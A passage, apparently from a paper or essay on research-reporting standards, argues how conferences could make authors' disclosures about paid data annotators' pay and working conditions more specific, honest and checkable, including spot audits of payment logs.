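Hidden repeats of 5 percent of items raise the labelling bill by 5 percent, and a small project would have too few repeats to detect anything but a very large change. The list therefore requires them only for large projects.

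### If reports become a formality

Authors may copy a standard paragraph, as some already do when they state that pay was fair. Overall reporting improved more slowly after the language-processing conferences introduced their checklist, so adding more questions may achieve little. Asking for numbers helps, because "$4.70 for the lowest-paid quarter" is harder to copy from another paper than "fair pay", and readers can check it against the piece rate and the time taken.

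The form also has to allow unwelcome answers. If reviewers punish authors who admit to low pay or no breaks, other authors will leave those items vague. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) avoids this by giving AI companies a point for disclosing labour protections even if they report having none. Conferences could likewise treat "none" and "unknown" as complete answers, and consider separately whether the conditions were acceptable.

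Authors may answer "unknown" because it is easiest, so those who do should have to say whom they asked and when. If several papers report that the same vendor refused to answer, other researchers can take that into account when choosing a vendor.

Conferences could also check a few reports against anonymised payment logs, which no conference checklist now requires. If 400 accepted papers used paid annotators, requesting logs for one in 50 would mean eight checks. Most false reports would go undetected, but authors would know that they might be asked for a log.
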